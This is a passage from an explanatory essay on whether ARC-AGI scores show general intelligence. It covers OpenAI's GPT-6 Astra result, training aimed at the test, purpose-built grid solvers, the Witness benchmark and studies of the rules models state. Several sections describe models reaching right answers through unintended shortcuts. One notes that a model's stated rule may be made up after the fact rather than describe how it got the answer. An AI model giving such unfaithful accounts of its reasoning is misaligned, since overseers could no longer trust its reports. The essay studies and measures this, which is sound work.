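Better models account for most of the progress, while the adapter turns a good score into an almost perfect one. In OpenAI's July experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings as Astra but scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier for Sol than the semi-private ones. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. On the standard harness, which gave neither model this help, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The best standard score has since risen to 81.2%, from below 1% in March.

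OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and notes in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings. The comparison therefore obscures how much of the gap came from the better model and how much from the better software. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage but later called 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter is better for comparing a model with people, who remembered their earlier moves and thoughts throughout the San Francisco tests. A person who forgot every thought after each key press and had only a notebook would probably do badly at first too. This makes it hard to accept success with the standard harness as a requirement for AGI, although a very capable system should eventually learn to keep a good notebook.

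### Astra's moves and the AGI claim

In its maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average, according to R&D World. The human median excludes everyone who got stuck. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That description is cautious, because if the average person scores about 48% on the public games, a system that scores 99.9% on similar ones is well ahead of most people at this task.

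Brockman's claim about AGI was more qualified than the headline phrase "Welcome to the AGI era", which came at the end of his remarks. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by The New Stack on the press briefing, where Brockman first called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

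Brockman went further when speaking personally, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and predicting that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term.

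ARC-AGI-3 was prominent evidence for OpenAI's AGI claim, but Brockman didn't present it as a definition of AGI. He didn't mention the test in any of these remarks, and the launch page also reports results in mathematics, programming, computer use and cybersecurity. TNW, however, writes that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score.

ARC Prize accepted the score, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation's main reason is that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. If a key moves a shape to the right once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one careful trial can settle a question. A shopkeeper who raises a price and then has a slow Monday learns much less, because the weather or a rival's sale may have kept customers away. This objection would also apply to a model that scored 100% on the standard harness,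 because it doesn't concern memory or hidden reasoning.

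## Can a system pass by being trained for the test?

A high score is also weaker evidence of general intelligence if developers prepared the system for the test. They can do this in three ways:

- Leaked tasks: the system has already seen the test's puzzles or games, perhaps with their solutions.
- Look-alike training: the system has practised on a huge number of similar tasks.
- A purpose-built solver: people design the system around the test's format, so it can do little or nothing else.

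Leaked tasks can make a score meaningless. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that ARC Prize released to demonstrate this. It gets 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people had made, so it would be useless on any other game.

Most leaks are less blatant, because public puzzles can end up in a model's training data unintentionally. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports Poetiq's finding that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private ARC tasks than on public ones, and names leaked data as the likely cause. But ARC Prize never matched the two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks for difficulty, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the drop.

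### How look-alike training works

A developer who can't get the hidden tasks can produce others like them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have the model solve them and write out its reasoning.
3. Check the answers automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers.
5. Start again with the improved model.

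If the model writes each puzzle's rule as a short program, the program can produce the correct grid, and a computer can compare that grid with the model's answer cell by cell. The training loop can then run through millions of puzzles without a person looking at any of them. Essays would be much harder to use this way because someone would have to mark them.

In the worked ARC puzzle described earlier, the solver lists coloured objects from largest to smallest. A model in this loop might practise listing objects from smallest to largest, from left to right, or by how many holes they have. If a hidden puzzle then requires listing them by height, the model has little left to work out, even though it has never seen that puzzle.

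Suppose the designers build every puzzle by combining three of 50 basic ideas. There are 19,600 combinations, so a million random practice puzzles would cover each one about 50 times. Keeping the test puzzles secret would then offer little protection, because the model would already have practised every combination. If the designers reserved another ten ideas for the test puzzles, the practice would help much less.

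### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Chollet and colleagues think that training on ARC-like material has helped models with the first two versions of the test. Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In the text version of a grid, each number stands for one of ARC's colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

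This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the model was trained on look-alike puzzles. The public tasks had been online since 2019, so it could have picked up the colour code from ordinary web pages, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

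ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores that could also reflect training for the test. The model got 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, somewhat less on ARC-AGI-2 and far less on ARC-AGI-3, so it did best on the versions that had been public the longest. But the later versions are also harder, so scores would probably fall in that order without any special training.

### Systems that can only solve grid puzzles

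Purpose-built solvers are easier to study because their makers often publish the details. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network with 27 million parameters scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. The network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The paper presented it as progress towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

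ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the network scored 32% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see what mattered:

- Replacing the two modules with a standard network of the same size cost about five percentage points at most.
- Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score it got with one.
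- Training it only on the example pairs from the 400 tasks in the test, without the other 560 training tasks, lowered its score from 41% to 31%.

So most of the score came from training on the examples for those tasks, rather than from skills learned on other puzzles. This isn't cheating, since the network wasn't trained on the test answers and people study the examples too. But the network learns each puzzle under an ID, and at test time it receives only that ID and the new grid. Someone has to retrain it before it can attempt a puzzle with an unfamiliar ID.

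The Tiny Recursive Model builds on this design. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the model's puzzle IDs with blank or random ones, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. This drop is less damning than it sounds if the ID is the network's only link to the examples, because a person shown the final grid without the examples would fail too.

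Their other results help explain the 40% score. The system normally answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and chooses the most common answer. With a single attempt at the original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. The system is named for its repeated revision, but it reached almost its full accuracy after one round.

A more recent system, described in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), does much better. It has 75 million parameters and solved about 76% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. The online workers in the *H-ARC* study averaged 60.2% on the same tasks with the same number of attempts. Training the model from scratch and running the test took just over four hours on one chip.

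Yet the model can't read a sentence, because its vocabulary is only 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for the layout. It trained only on ARC-related data, including recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged versions of the example pairs from the tasks it would face. Its designers also gave it the coordinates of every cell and added checks that reject implausible answers, such as a grid of the wrong size. Some of the intelligence behind its answers therefore came from its designers, as with a program that stores perfect moves for noughts and crosses.

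This model shows that a system with no general intelligence can beat the average person on ARC-AGI-1, so the score alone is weak evidence of general intelligence. The same score would be much better evidence if it came from a general-purpose model that nobody had prepared for the test.

The Cognizant model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so this approach worked less well on the harder puzzles. That may soon change, since the 76-million-parameter contest entry mentioned earlier scored about twice as high.

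### The Witness benchmark

Outsiders can't see what the leading companies' models were trained on, but they can try the models on a similar test that developers had less reason to target. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one based on the idea behind *The Witness*, a 2016 video game. The player draws a path across a grid and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. In the original game, for instance, some paths have to separate black squares from white ones.

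In the benchmark, published in September 2026, a model sees the board as text, moves in four directions and submits a path. If the path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells at fault. The benchmark has 17 private games with 20 levels each. The main score covers the first five levels, which introduce the rules, and uses nearly the same formula as ARC-AGI-3. The human baseline is less representative than ARC-AGI-3's because it comes from members of the research team who didn't know the rules.

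Ning and colleagues tested 18 models, with five runs per game. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 36.4, but solved only 24% of the levels. The table compares four of the models' scores with their ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard harness.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
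| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only a third more on the first five Witness levels. Astra scored twice as much as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but slightly less on those five levels. One would expect these results if developers had trained their models specifically for ARC-AGI-3. But over all 20 levels, Astra came first and scored more than three times as much as Sol, so the progress looks less narrow.

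Ning had raised the possibility of genre-specific training in July, after trying Opus 5 on an earlier version of Witness. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 roughly tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 in that test, and that its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Anthropic could have done such training, because it developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

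There are other explanations. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. And Opus 5 may have known the familiar game's rules from reading about *The Witness*, whose original rules are publicly documented, as Ning and colleagues note.

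Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Witness harness gives the model a clearly labelled board and stores the rules it has proposed. The September paper reports that with a bare harness more like ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 5's score fell from 30.6 to 11.3 and Opus 4.8's from 22.8 to 3.3. Opus 5 scored a third higher than Opus 4.8 with the Witness harness, but more than three times as high with the bare one. Its improvement may therefore look small on Witness partly because the harness helps the older model proportionally more.

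Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The results can't show which data Anthropic used or whether it was aiming at the test. They also can't rule out that Opus 5 simply became better at reading grids and remembering rules without help.

However, Witness gives a reason not to generalise too far from ARC-AGI-3. In a separate experiment on eight public games, with extended reasoning turned off, Ning and colleagues told the models the rules. This raised Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8 and Astra's from 63.7 to 98.6, while general advice of the same length helped only a little. Both models could apply the rules almost perfectly but often struggled to discover them, and discovering rules is one of the main abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests.

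### How test makers try to prevent it

Keeping tasks secret stops a system from memorising their solutions, unless the tasks leak. But even if none leak, developers can train the system on imitations of the public tasks, which can prepare it for hidden tasks that resemble them.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses hidden games that differ from the public ones, with harder levels and a wider range of mechanics. It also has far fewer public examples than ARC-AGI-2, which has roughly ten public tasks for every private one. Most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. Astra can't have scored 99.9% on the semi-private games by memorising the public ones.

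But developers can also work from the design rules, which ARC Prize published. Ning and colleagues built an automated system that turns a description of a rule into a playable game and checks that the game can be solved. It rejected only 5 of 42 candidate rules, and its games run on ARC-AGI-3's official software. A large company could generate thousands of games this way, with many kinds of mechanics.

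Making the hidden games more difficult also makes overfitting harder to detect. When the hidden and public tasks are equally difficult, a much lower score on the hidden ones suggests overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games than on the public ones, but that drop could come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

Designers can also check whether each game is new. ARC Prize compares its games with one another and tries to avoid anything like existing video games. But designers can't compare a game with practice material that a company keeps private. Ning and colleagues, who run a similar check, say it can't guarantee that a rule is new to a model.

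ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard because developers may have used those games while building their systems. Companies can still advertise these scores themselves, as OpenAI did with Sol's 38.3%. ARC Prize also wants the leaderboard to show only systems that were not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, and it counts training on many artificial games that resemble the benchmark's as special preparation. It can enforce this rule for the harness by supplying its own, but it largely has to trust companies about the training.

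Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further and keeps the game secret. The benchmark has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, any examples or the models' answers. A company would find it hard to create similar puzzles for training without knowing the game, though it could still identify the game from the requests its model receives. The secrecy also means outsiders can't judge whether the puzzles are any good.

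### People practise too

Someone might object that this is unfair to machines. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had not seen its games, but many had surely played other video games. They may have guessed at once that a shrinking bar meant they were running out of moves. Nobody disqualifies a person from an intelligence test for doing puzzles as a child, and a student who practises hundreds of algebra problems and can then solve new ones has learned algebra.

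How good this reply is depends on what AGI means. If AGI means having the breadth of human ability, how a system got its abilities doesn't matter. If it also means learning as efficiently as a person, a million practice puzzles count against the system, as they do under Chollet's definition.

Even on the first definition, a test covers only a small sample of what people can do. A learner driver who prepares for the driving test by memorising the examiner's route may pass without being able to drive anywhere else. A learner who prepares by practising on many roads, including that route, may become a good driver who can handle other roads too.

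Training on similar games can also cause errors. ARC Prize found that earlier models sometimes misidentified an ARC-AGI-3 game as one from their training data.

### What transfer would show

Ning and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether practice with some puzzle games helps a model solve others. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 22 of their public games and rewarded it for every level it solved. Its score on the private games, whose rules were not in the training set, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. A smaller model did not improve with the same training.

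They then tested the larger model on four outside benchmarks, with tasks such as decoding invented ciphers and discovering physical laws by experiment. Its scores rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). So practising a genre can improve a model's performance outside it. But the improvement was small, and all four benchmarks also involve finding hidden rules or testing hypotheses.

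Much of what the model learned seems to have been a more specific skill, carrying out rules on this kind of board. On the public validation games, training raised its score from 10.1 to 47.7 when the researchers told it the rules, but only from 8.0 to 15.9 when it had to discover them itself.

A company could get a clearer answer by comparing two copies of a leading model. One copy would practise on ARC-like games, while the other would get the same amount of unrelated training. The company would then test both on tasks less and less like the games. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers. Each number is the practised copy's lead over the other, in percentage points.

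| Task | If it learned the genre | If it learned to learn |
|---|---|---|
| New ARC-AGI-3 games | 50 | 50 |
| Path-drawing puzzles | 10 | 40 |
| An invented card game with bluffing | 1 | 30 |
| Finding the fault in an unfamiliar machine | 0 | 25 |

An advantage that lasted to the bottom of the table would be strong evidence that the practice had improved the model's general ability to learn. The comparison would work only if neither copy had trained on anything like the later tasks. Researchers outside the company can't create the two copies, but they can compare successive models on many different tests with the same harness. Kamradt similarly said that researchers would need detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks to judge how broad Opus 5's improvement is.

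## Does a right answer show the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test?

A system can solve a puzzle that nobody prepared it for without using the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test. Even if general intelligence guarantees success at a test, success doesn't show general intelligence. Inferring that it does is a fallacy called affirming the consequent, and Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, accuses people who read AGI into benchmark scores of committing it. Roitblat points out that someone who finds the cookie jar empty doesn't know from that alone who took the cookies.

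Roitblat also discusses an old puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A better solver notices that each domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of each. Both methods give the right answer, but the second works just as quickly on a much larger board.

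### Who did the reasoning?

Roitblat imagines a way to solve the ARC puzzles that leaves almost no reasoning to the model:

1. A program generates all the grid patterns that fit the puzzles' constraints.
2. People pick out the patterns that make sense in terms of core knowledge.
3. They label each pattern with the transformations it could illustrate.
4. Another program applies those transformations, and people check the results.
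5. The model learns to report the labels.

Roitblat finds this plausible because the puzzles draw on a short list of basic ideas and have to make sense to people, so there may be fairly few patterns to learn.

Nobody could carry out the first step literally, because there are 10^900 ways to colour a full-sized grid. The labellers would have to collect rules instead of grids, and a hidden test set would measure how complete their collection was. Hiding the puzzles therefore addresses part of the objection, but solving them doesn't show whether the system or its trainers worked out the rules. Hiding them also doesn't stop the system from using a shortcut it finds in the examples.

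Roitblat goes too far, though, in saying that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of a success. Affirming the consequent is a mistake in a proof, but by Bayes' rule a right answer can still be evidence of the intended reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models reach right answers without that reasoning, which researchers can investigate.

### Asking models for the rule

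Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this by asking models to explain their answers. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside, or same and different. Each idea has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tests. The designers meant them to be easy for people.

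The main models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as rows of numbers from 0 to 9 (the text condition) or as a picture of the coloured grids (the image condition). In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. They had one attempt at each test and had to return the answer grid and the rule they had used.

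The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and explained their rules. The study kept explanations only for right answers.

The researchers read the rules and gave each one of three grades:

- Intended: the rule fits the examples and captures the idea the designer had in mind.
- Unintended: the rule fits the examples but misses that idea.
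- Wrong: the rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to extract a shape that lies on top of a background pattern. The grids below are a simplified version, with Y for yellow and dots for black.

```
Example               Test A               Test B

R B R B R             R B R B R            R B Y B R
B G G R B     G G     B R B R B            B Y Y Y B
R G R B R  →  G .     R B Y B R  →  ?      R B R B R  →  ?
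B R B R B             B Y Y Y B            B R B R B
R B R B R             R B R B R            R B R B R
```

A person in the earlier study wrote that the solver should take the shape imposed on the background. The o3 model's rule was to find the only colour missing from both the first row and first column, crop the smallest rectangle around it, and black out the rest.

In test A, both rules give the same correct answer, a yellow cell above a row of three. In test B, the shape touches the top edge. A solver looking for a shape gives the same answer as before, but o3's rule fails because yellow now appears in the first row. If a benchmark contains only test A, the score can't distinguish the two solvers, even if the puzzle has been kept private.

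### What the rules revealed

The latest version of the paper, which has a new title, gives these results for the text condition with Python. The last four columns break down the right answers by the grade of the rule.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
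| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The o3 model slightly outscored people, but 27% of its right answers came with a rule that missed the intended idea. Among the human answers with a rule clear enough to grade, the figure was 9%.

Some of the shortcuts relied on the numbers that stood for colours. In one puzzle about above and below, the cells that mattered happened to have the higher colour number in every example, so o3's rule used the largest number and ignored the cells' positions. Someone looking at a picture couldn't make that mistake, because they would see only colours, with no numbers to compare.

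In a follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on puzzles whose ten digits they had replaced with symbols such as "?" and "&". This leaves every puzzle logically the same. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks had made the model's skill depend on the usual digits. But rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a language model to read.

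Other shortcuts had nothing to do with numbers. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. This tends to work because upper shapes hide parts of lower ones. It would have given the right answer on all of that puzzle's test grids, so a few extra tests won't expose every shortcut.

The grades involve judgement. Gemini's rule for erasing magenta cells depended on whether they touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers graded this rule as unintended because it didn't mention being outside a shape, but a programmer might well define "outside" as connected to the edge. Some of the rules graded as unintended may be the intended idea in unfamiliar words.

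### Right rule, wrong answer

The *H-ARC* study's distinction between performance and competence also applies to models. o3's performance could overstate its competence when puzzles were presented as text, and understated it when they were presented as images. The next table compares how often each model gave the right answer with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its answer was right.

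| | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Images: right answer | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When given the puzzles as images, Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the grid's size, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up colours. The researchers found such visual mistakes in about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. With Python, o3 could use image-processing software to measure the grid, but without it, o3 got only 5.6% of the image tests right.

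When given the puzzles as text, Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often, but Claude more often failed to carry it out, so its much lower score doesn't show that it was worse at abstraction. Claude also lost points for formatting. In the text condition without Python, its score rose from 60% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

Some of the gap between images and text reflects a real difference in reasoning, since both models also stated the intended rule less often with images. But if a test counts only right answers, trouble seeing or drawing a grid looks the same as trouble reasoning about it.

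### Do newer models understand the rules better?

These results come mostly from 2025 models, and newer ones get many more of the original puzzles right. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 87% of the original ConceptARC tests right, compared with 77% for o3 in its best run.

The researchers also built a generator and used it to make 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 63% on these. The researchers judged the new puzzles no harder than the old ones, so they suspect that some models had seen the old ones in training. Testing people on the new puzzles would have been a useful check, but they didn't do this.

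Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of three. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If it always found either the complete rule or none of it, it would solve all ten in close to 63% of the puzzles, its average score. If its mistakes fell at random, it would do so in about 1%. The actual figure is between the two, which fits a mixture of complete rules, partial rules and slips. Slips alone can have a large effect, since a model that applies the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

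Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal activity after the models had read the examples, rather than grading the rules they stated. They measured how often the activity for one puzzle was closer to the activity for a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to the activity for a puzzle with a different operation. Chance would give 50%. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B the figure reached 73%, and it was 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent something more abstract than the look of the grids, but the study doesn't show that it uses this information to produce its answers.

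For newer models from the leading companies, the best evidence comes from Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. The researchers reasoned that someone who really knows a rule can do more with it than transform one grid. They gave five models the examples from a puzzle and set five tasks:

- Write a program that carries out the rule.
- Say which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule.
- Invent a new pair that follows it.
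- Repair a pair that breaks it.
- Work backwards from an output grid to a possible input grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five tasks on 47%, 58% and 38% of them, respectively. On 50 new puzzles, none of the five models passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

There is no human score to compare with the 8%. The researchers checked only that at least one team member could solve each new puzzle in the usual way, and people might also get one of five tasks wrong. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. A smaller experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it on ten new versions of the tasks for each puzzle. It failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

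Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A low figure is to be expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a program that gives correct results. Each task began in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see its program, so it may have failed to find the rule the second time rather than found it and failed to apply it.

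Newer models are therefore much better at producing the right grid, but they still use the same rule unreliably. Neither study includes Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so this evidence doesn't show whether the models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 have the same weakness.

### When failures have a visible cause

A wrong answer can be as hard to interpret as a right one. In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings.

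The most common problem was that a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, the symbol-matching game, might be like Breakout, "with bricks at the top and a paddle". These mistakes hurt the models' play because they made many moves based on the wrong theory. The first guess was reasonable, and people surely make similar ones.

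Clearing a level didn't always help a model with the next one either. Opus 4.7 cleared a level of ka59 on a false theory, but it cleared the first level of ar25 with a correct one, that some movements were mirrored. On the second level it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirroring, but kept switching between comparisons with other games instead of acting on it. ARC Prize concluded that Opus committed too firmly to wrong theories and that GPT-5.5 struggled to settle on any theory.

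For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize based this diagnosis on a separate run with a different setup, because the model didn't reveal its reasoning in the scored runs. The standard harness also discarded models' earlier reasoning, and OpenAI blamed this for much of the confusion shown by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model. A model that no longer has its reasons for rejecting Breakout may well consider it again. OpenAI didn't repeat the analysis for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so it isn't clear how many of their mistakes came from the discarded reasoning.

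The replays are still more informative than the scores. Two models might both score zero, one because it can't identify what a key does and the other because it can but can't make a plan, and they would need different improvements.

### Does it matter how a system gets the answer?

One reply to the ConceptARC results is that people take shortcuts too, and they do, though apparently less often. The gap between o3's 27% and people's 9% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't grade 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those were shortcuts or mistakes, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since unclear writing isn't a sign of a bad rule. People also missed the intended idea in a different way. When they missed it, they mentioned objects about as often as usual, while the models' shortcuts mentioned objects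 less often than their intended rules did.

A stated rule may also not describe how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 in text. This rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the answer, but a model could still produce a grid in one way and then make up a rule that fits it, just as a person can make up a reason for a choice made on instinct.

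Researchers can use pairs like tests A and B above instead of relying on a solver's explanations. If a solver gets A right and B wrong, it probably relied on something that changed between them. If it gets both right, along with many other variations, it is less likely to have used a shortcut. PotARCin and the ten test grids in *ConceptARC at Scale* are steps toward this kind of testing.

The remaining reply is that AGI is about what a system can do, so its methods are irrelevant. Roitblat accepts this for narrow jobs. If a hospital's program reads X-rays accurately, it hardly matters whether it works the way a radiologist does, because the test is a sample of the job the program will do.

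No test of AGI can sample everything that people can do. Anyone who infers broad ability from a few hundred puzzles is assuming that the method used to solve them will also work on other tasks, and some methods won't. The colour argument for the chessboard carries over to other tiling problems, while a search through arrangements has to start again for each board. So even someone who defines AGI purely by performance has a reason to care about method, because it helps predict performance on untested tasks. That reason would disappear if a system did as well as people across the full range of human tasks, including ones designed to defeat shortcuts.

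## Does puzzle-solving carry over between text, images, video and sound?

On ConceptARC, o3 sometimes relied on the numbers that stood for colours, a shortcut that isn't available when the puzzle is presented as a picture. A solver that had found the intended rule could still apply it to a picture or a tune, so changing a puzzle's form is a good way to expose shortcuts.

There is good reason to test for AGI in several modalities. If a system can find the same abstract rule in letters, pictures, sounds and film, its ability probably doesn't depend on any one format and is more likely to carry over to new material. *XModBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle text, images and sound, uses the term cross-modal consistency for part of this idea, meaning that a model gives the same answer whether the content arrives as speech, writing or pictures. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since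 a model could give the same wrong answer in every format.

### One rule in four forms

Take the rule "repeat the sequence in reverse order". The solver gets a few examples and then has to continue a new sequence.

| Form | Example | New sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | K T M → M T K | R B X J | J X B R |
| Coloured shapes | Red circle, blue square, green star → green star, blue square, red circle | Blue star, red square, red circle, green circle | Green circle, red circle, red square, blue star |
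| Tones | Low, high, middle → middle, high, low | High, low, low, middle | Middle, low, low, high |
| Silent clip | A puppet bows, jumps, waves → waves, jumps, bows | Jumps, waves, sits, bows | Bows, sits, waves, jumps |

A matched test would keep the rule, the number of examples and the length of the sequences the same in every form. The examples in each form would also have to exclude the same wrong rules. For instance, swapping the first and last of three letters gives the same result as reversing their order, so each form needs at least one example with four or more items to distinguish the two rules.

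Even then, the four versions aren't perfectly equivalent. In the clip, "reverse" could mean running the film backwards, so the puppet's jump would begin with the landing. A piano note played backwards swells instead of fading. Designers can avoid some of these problems by using steady tones and symmetrical shapes.

Memory demands are harder to equalise, because letters stay on the page while tones are gone once they have played. In *RAIL* (2026), a test of auditory abilities, people could hear each clip only once, whereas the human testers in *SonicBench* (2026) heard each one three times. A fair comparison needs the same replay rule throughout and human scores on every version of the puzzle. If people also do worse with tones than with letters, a similar drop in a model's score isn't evidence of a weakness particular to the model.

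Testers should count how many rules a system solves in every form, as well as its average score. Suppose a model is tested on the same rules in text, images, video and sound, and solves 80% of them in each form. If it solves the same rules each time, it solves 80% in all four forms. If its successes in different forms are unrelated, it solves only about 41% (0.8⁴) in all four. Its average score is 80% in both cases.

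### Perception or reasoning?

Suppose a model identifies a sequence of tones correctly 70% of the time and, when it does, works out the answer 90% of the time. It will score 63%. A model with these two rates swapped will also score 63%, although its main weakness is reasoning rather than hearing.

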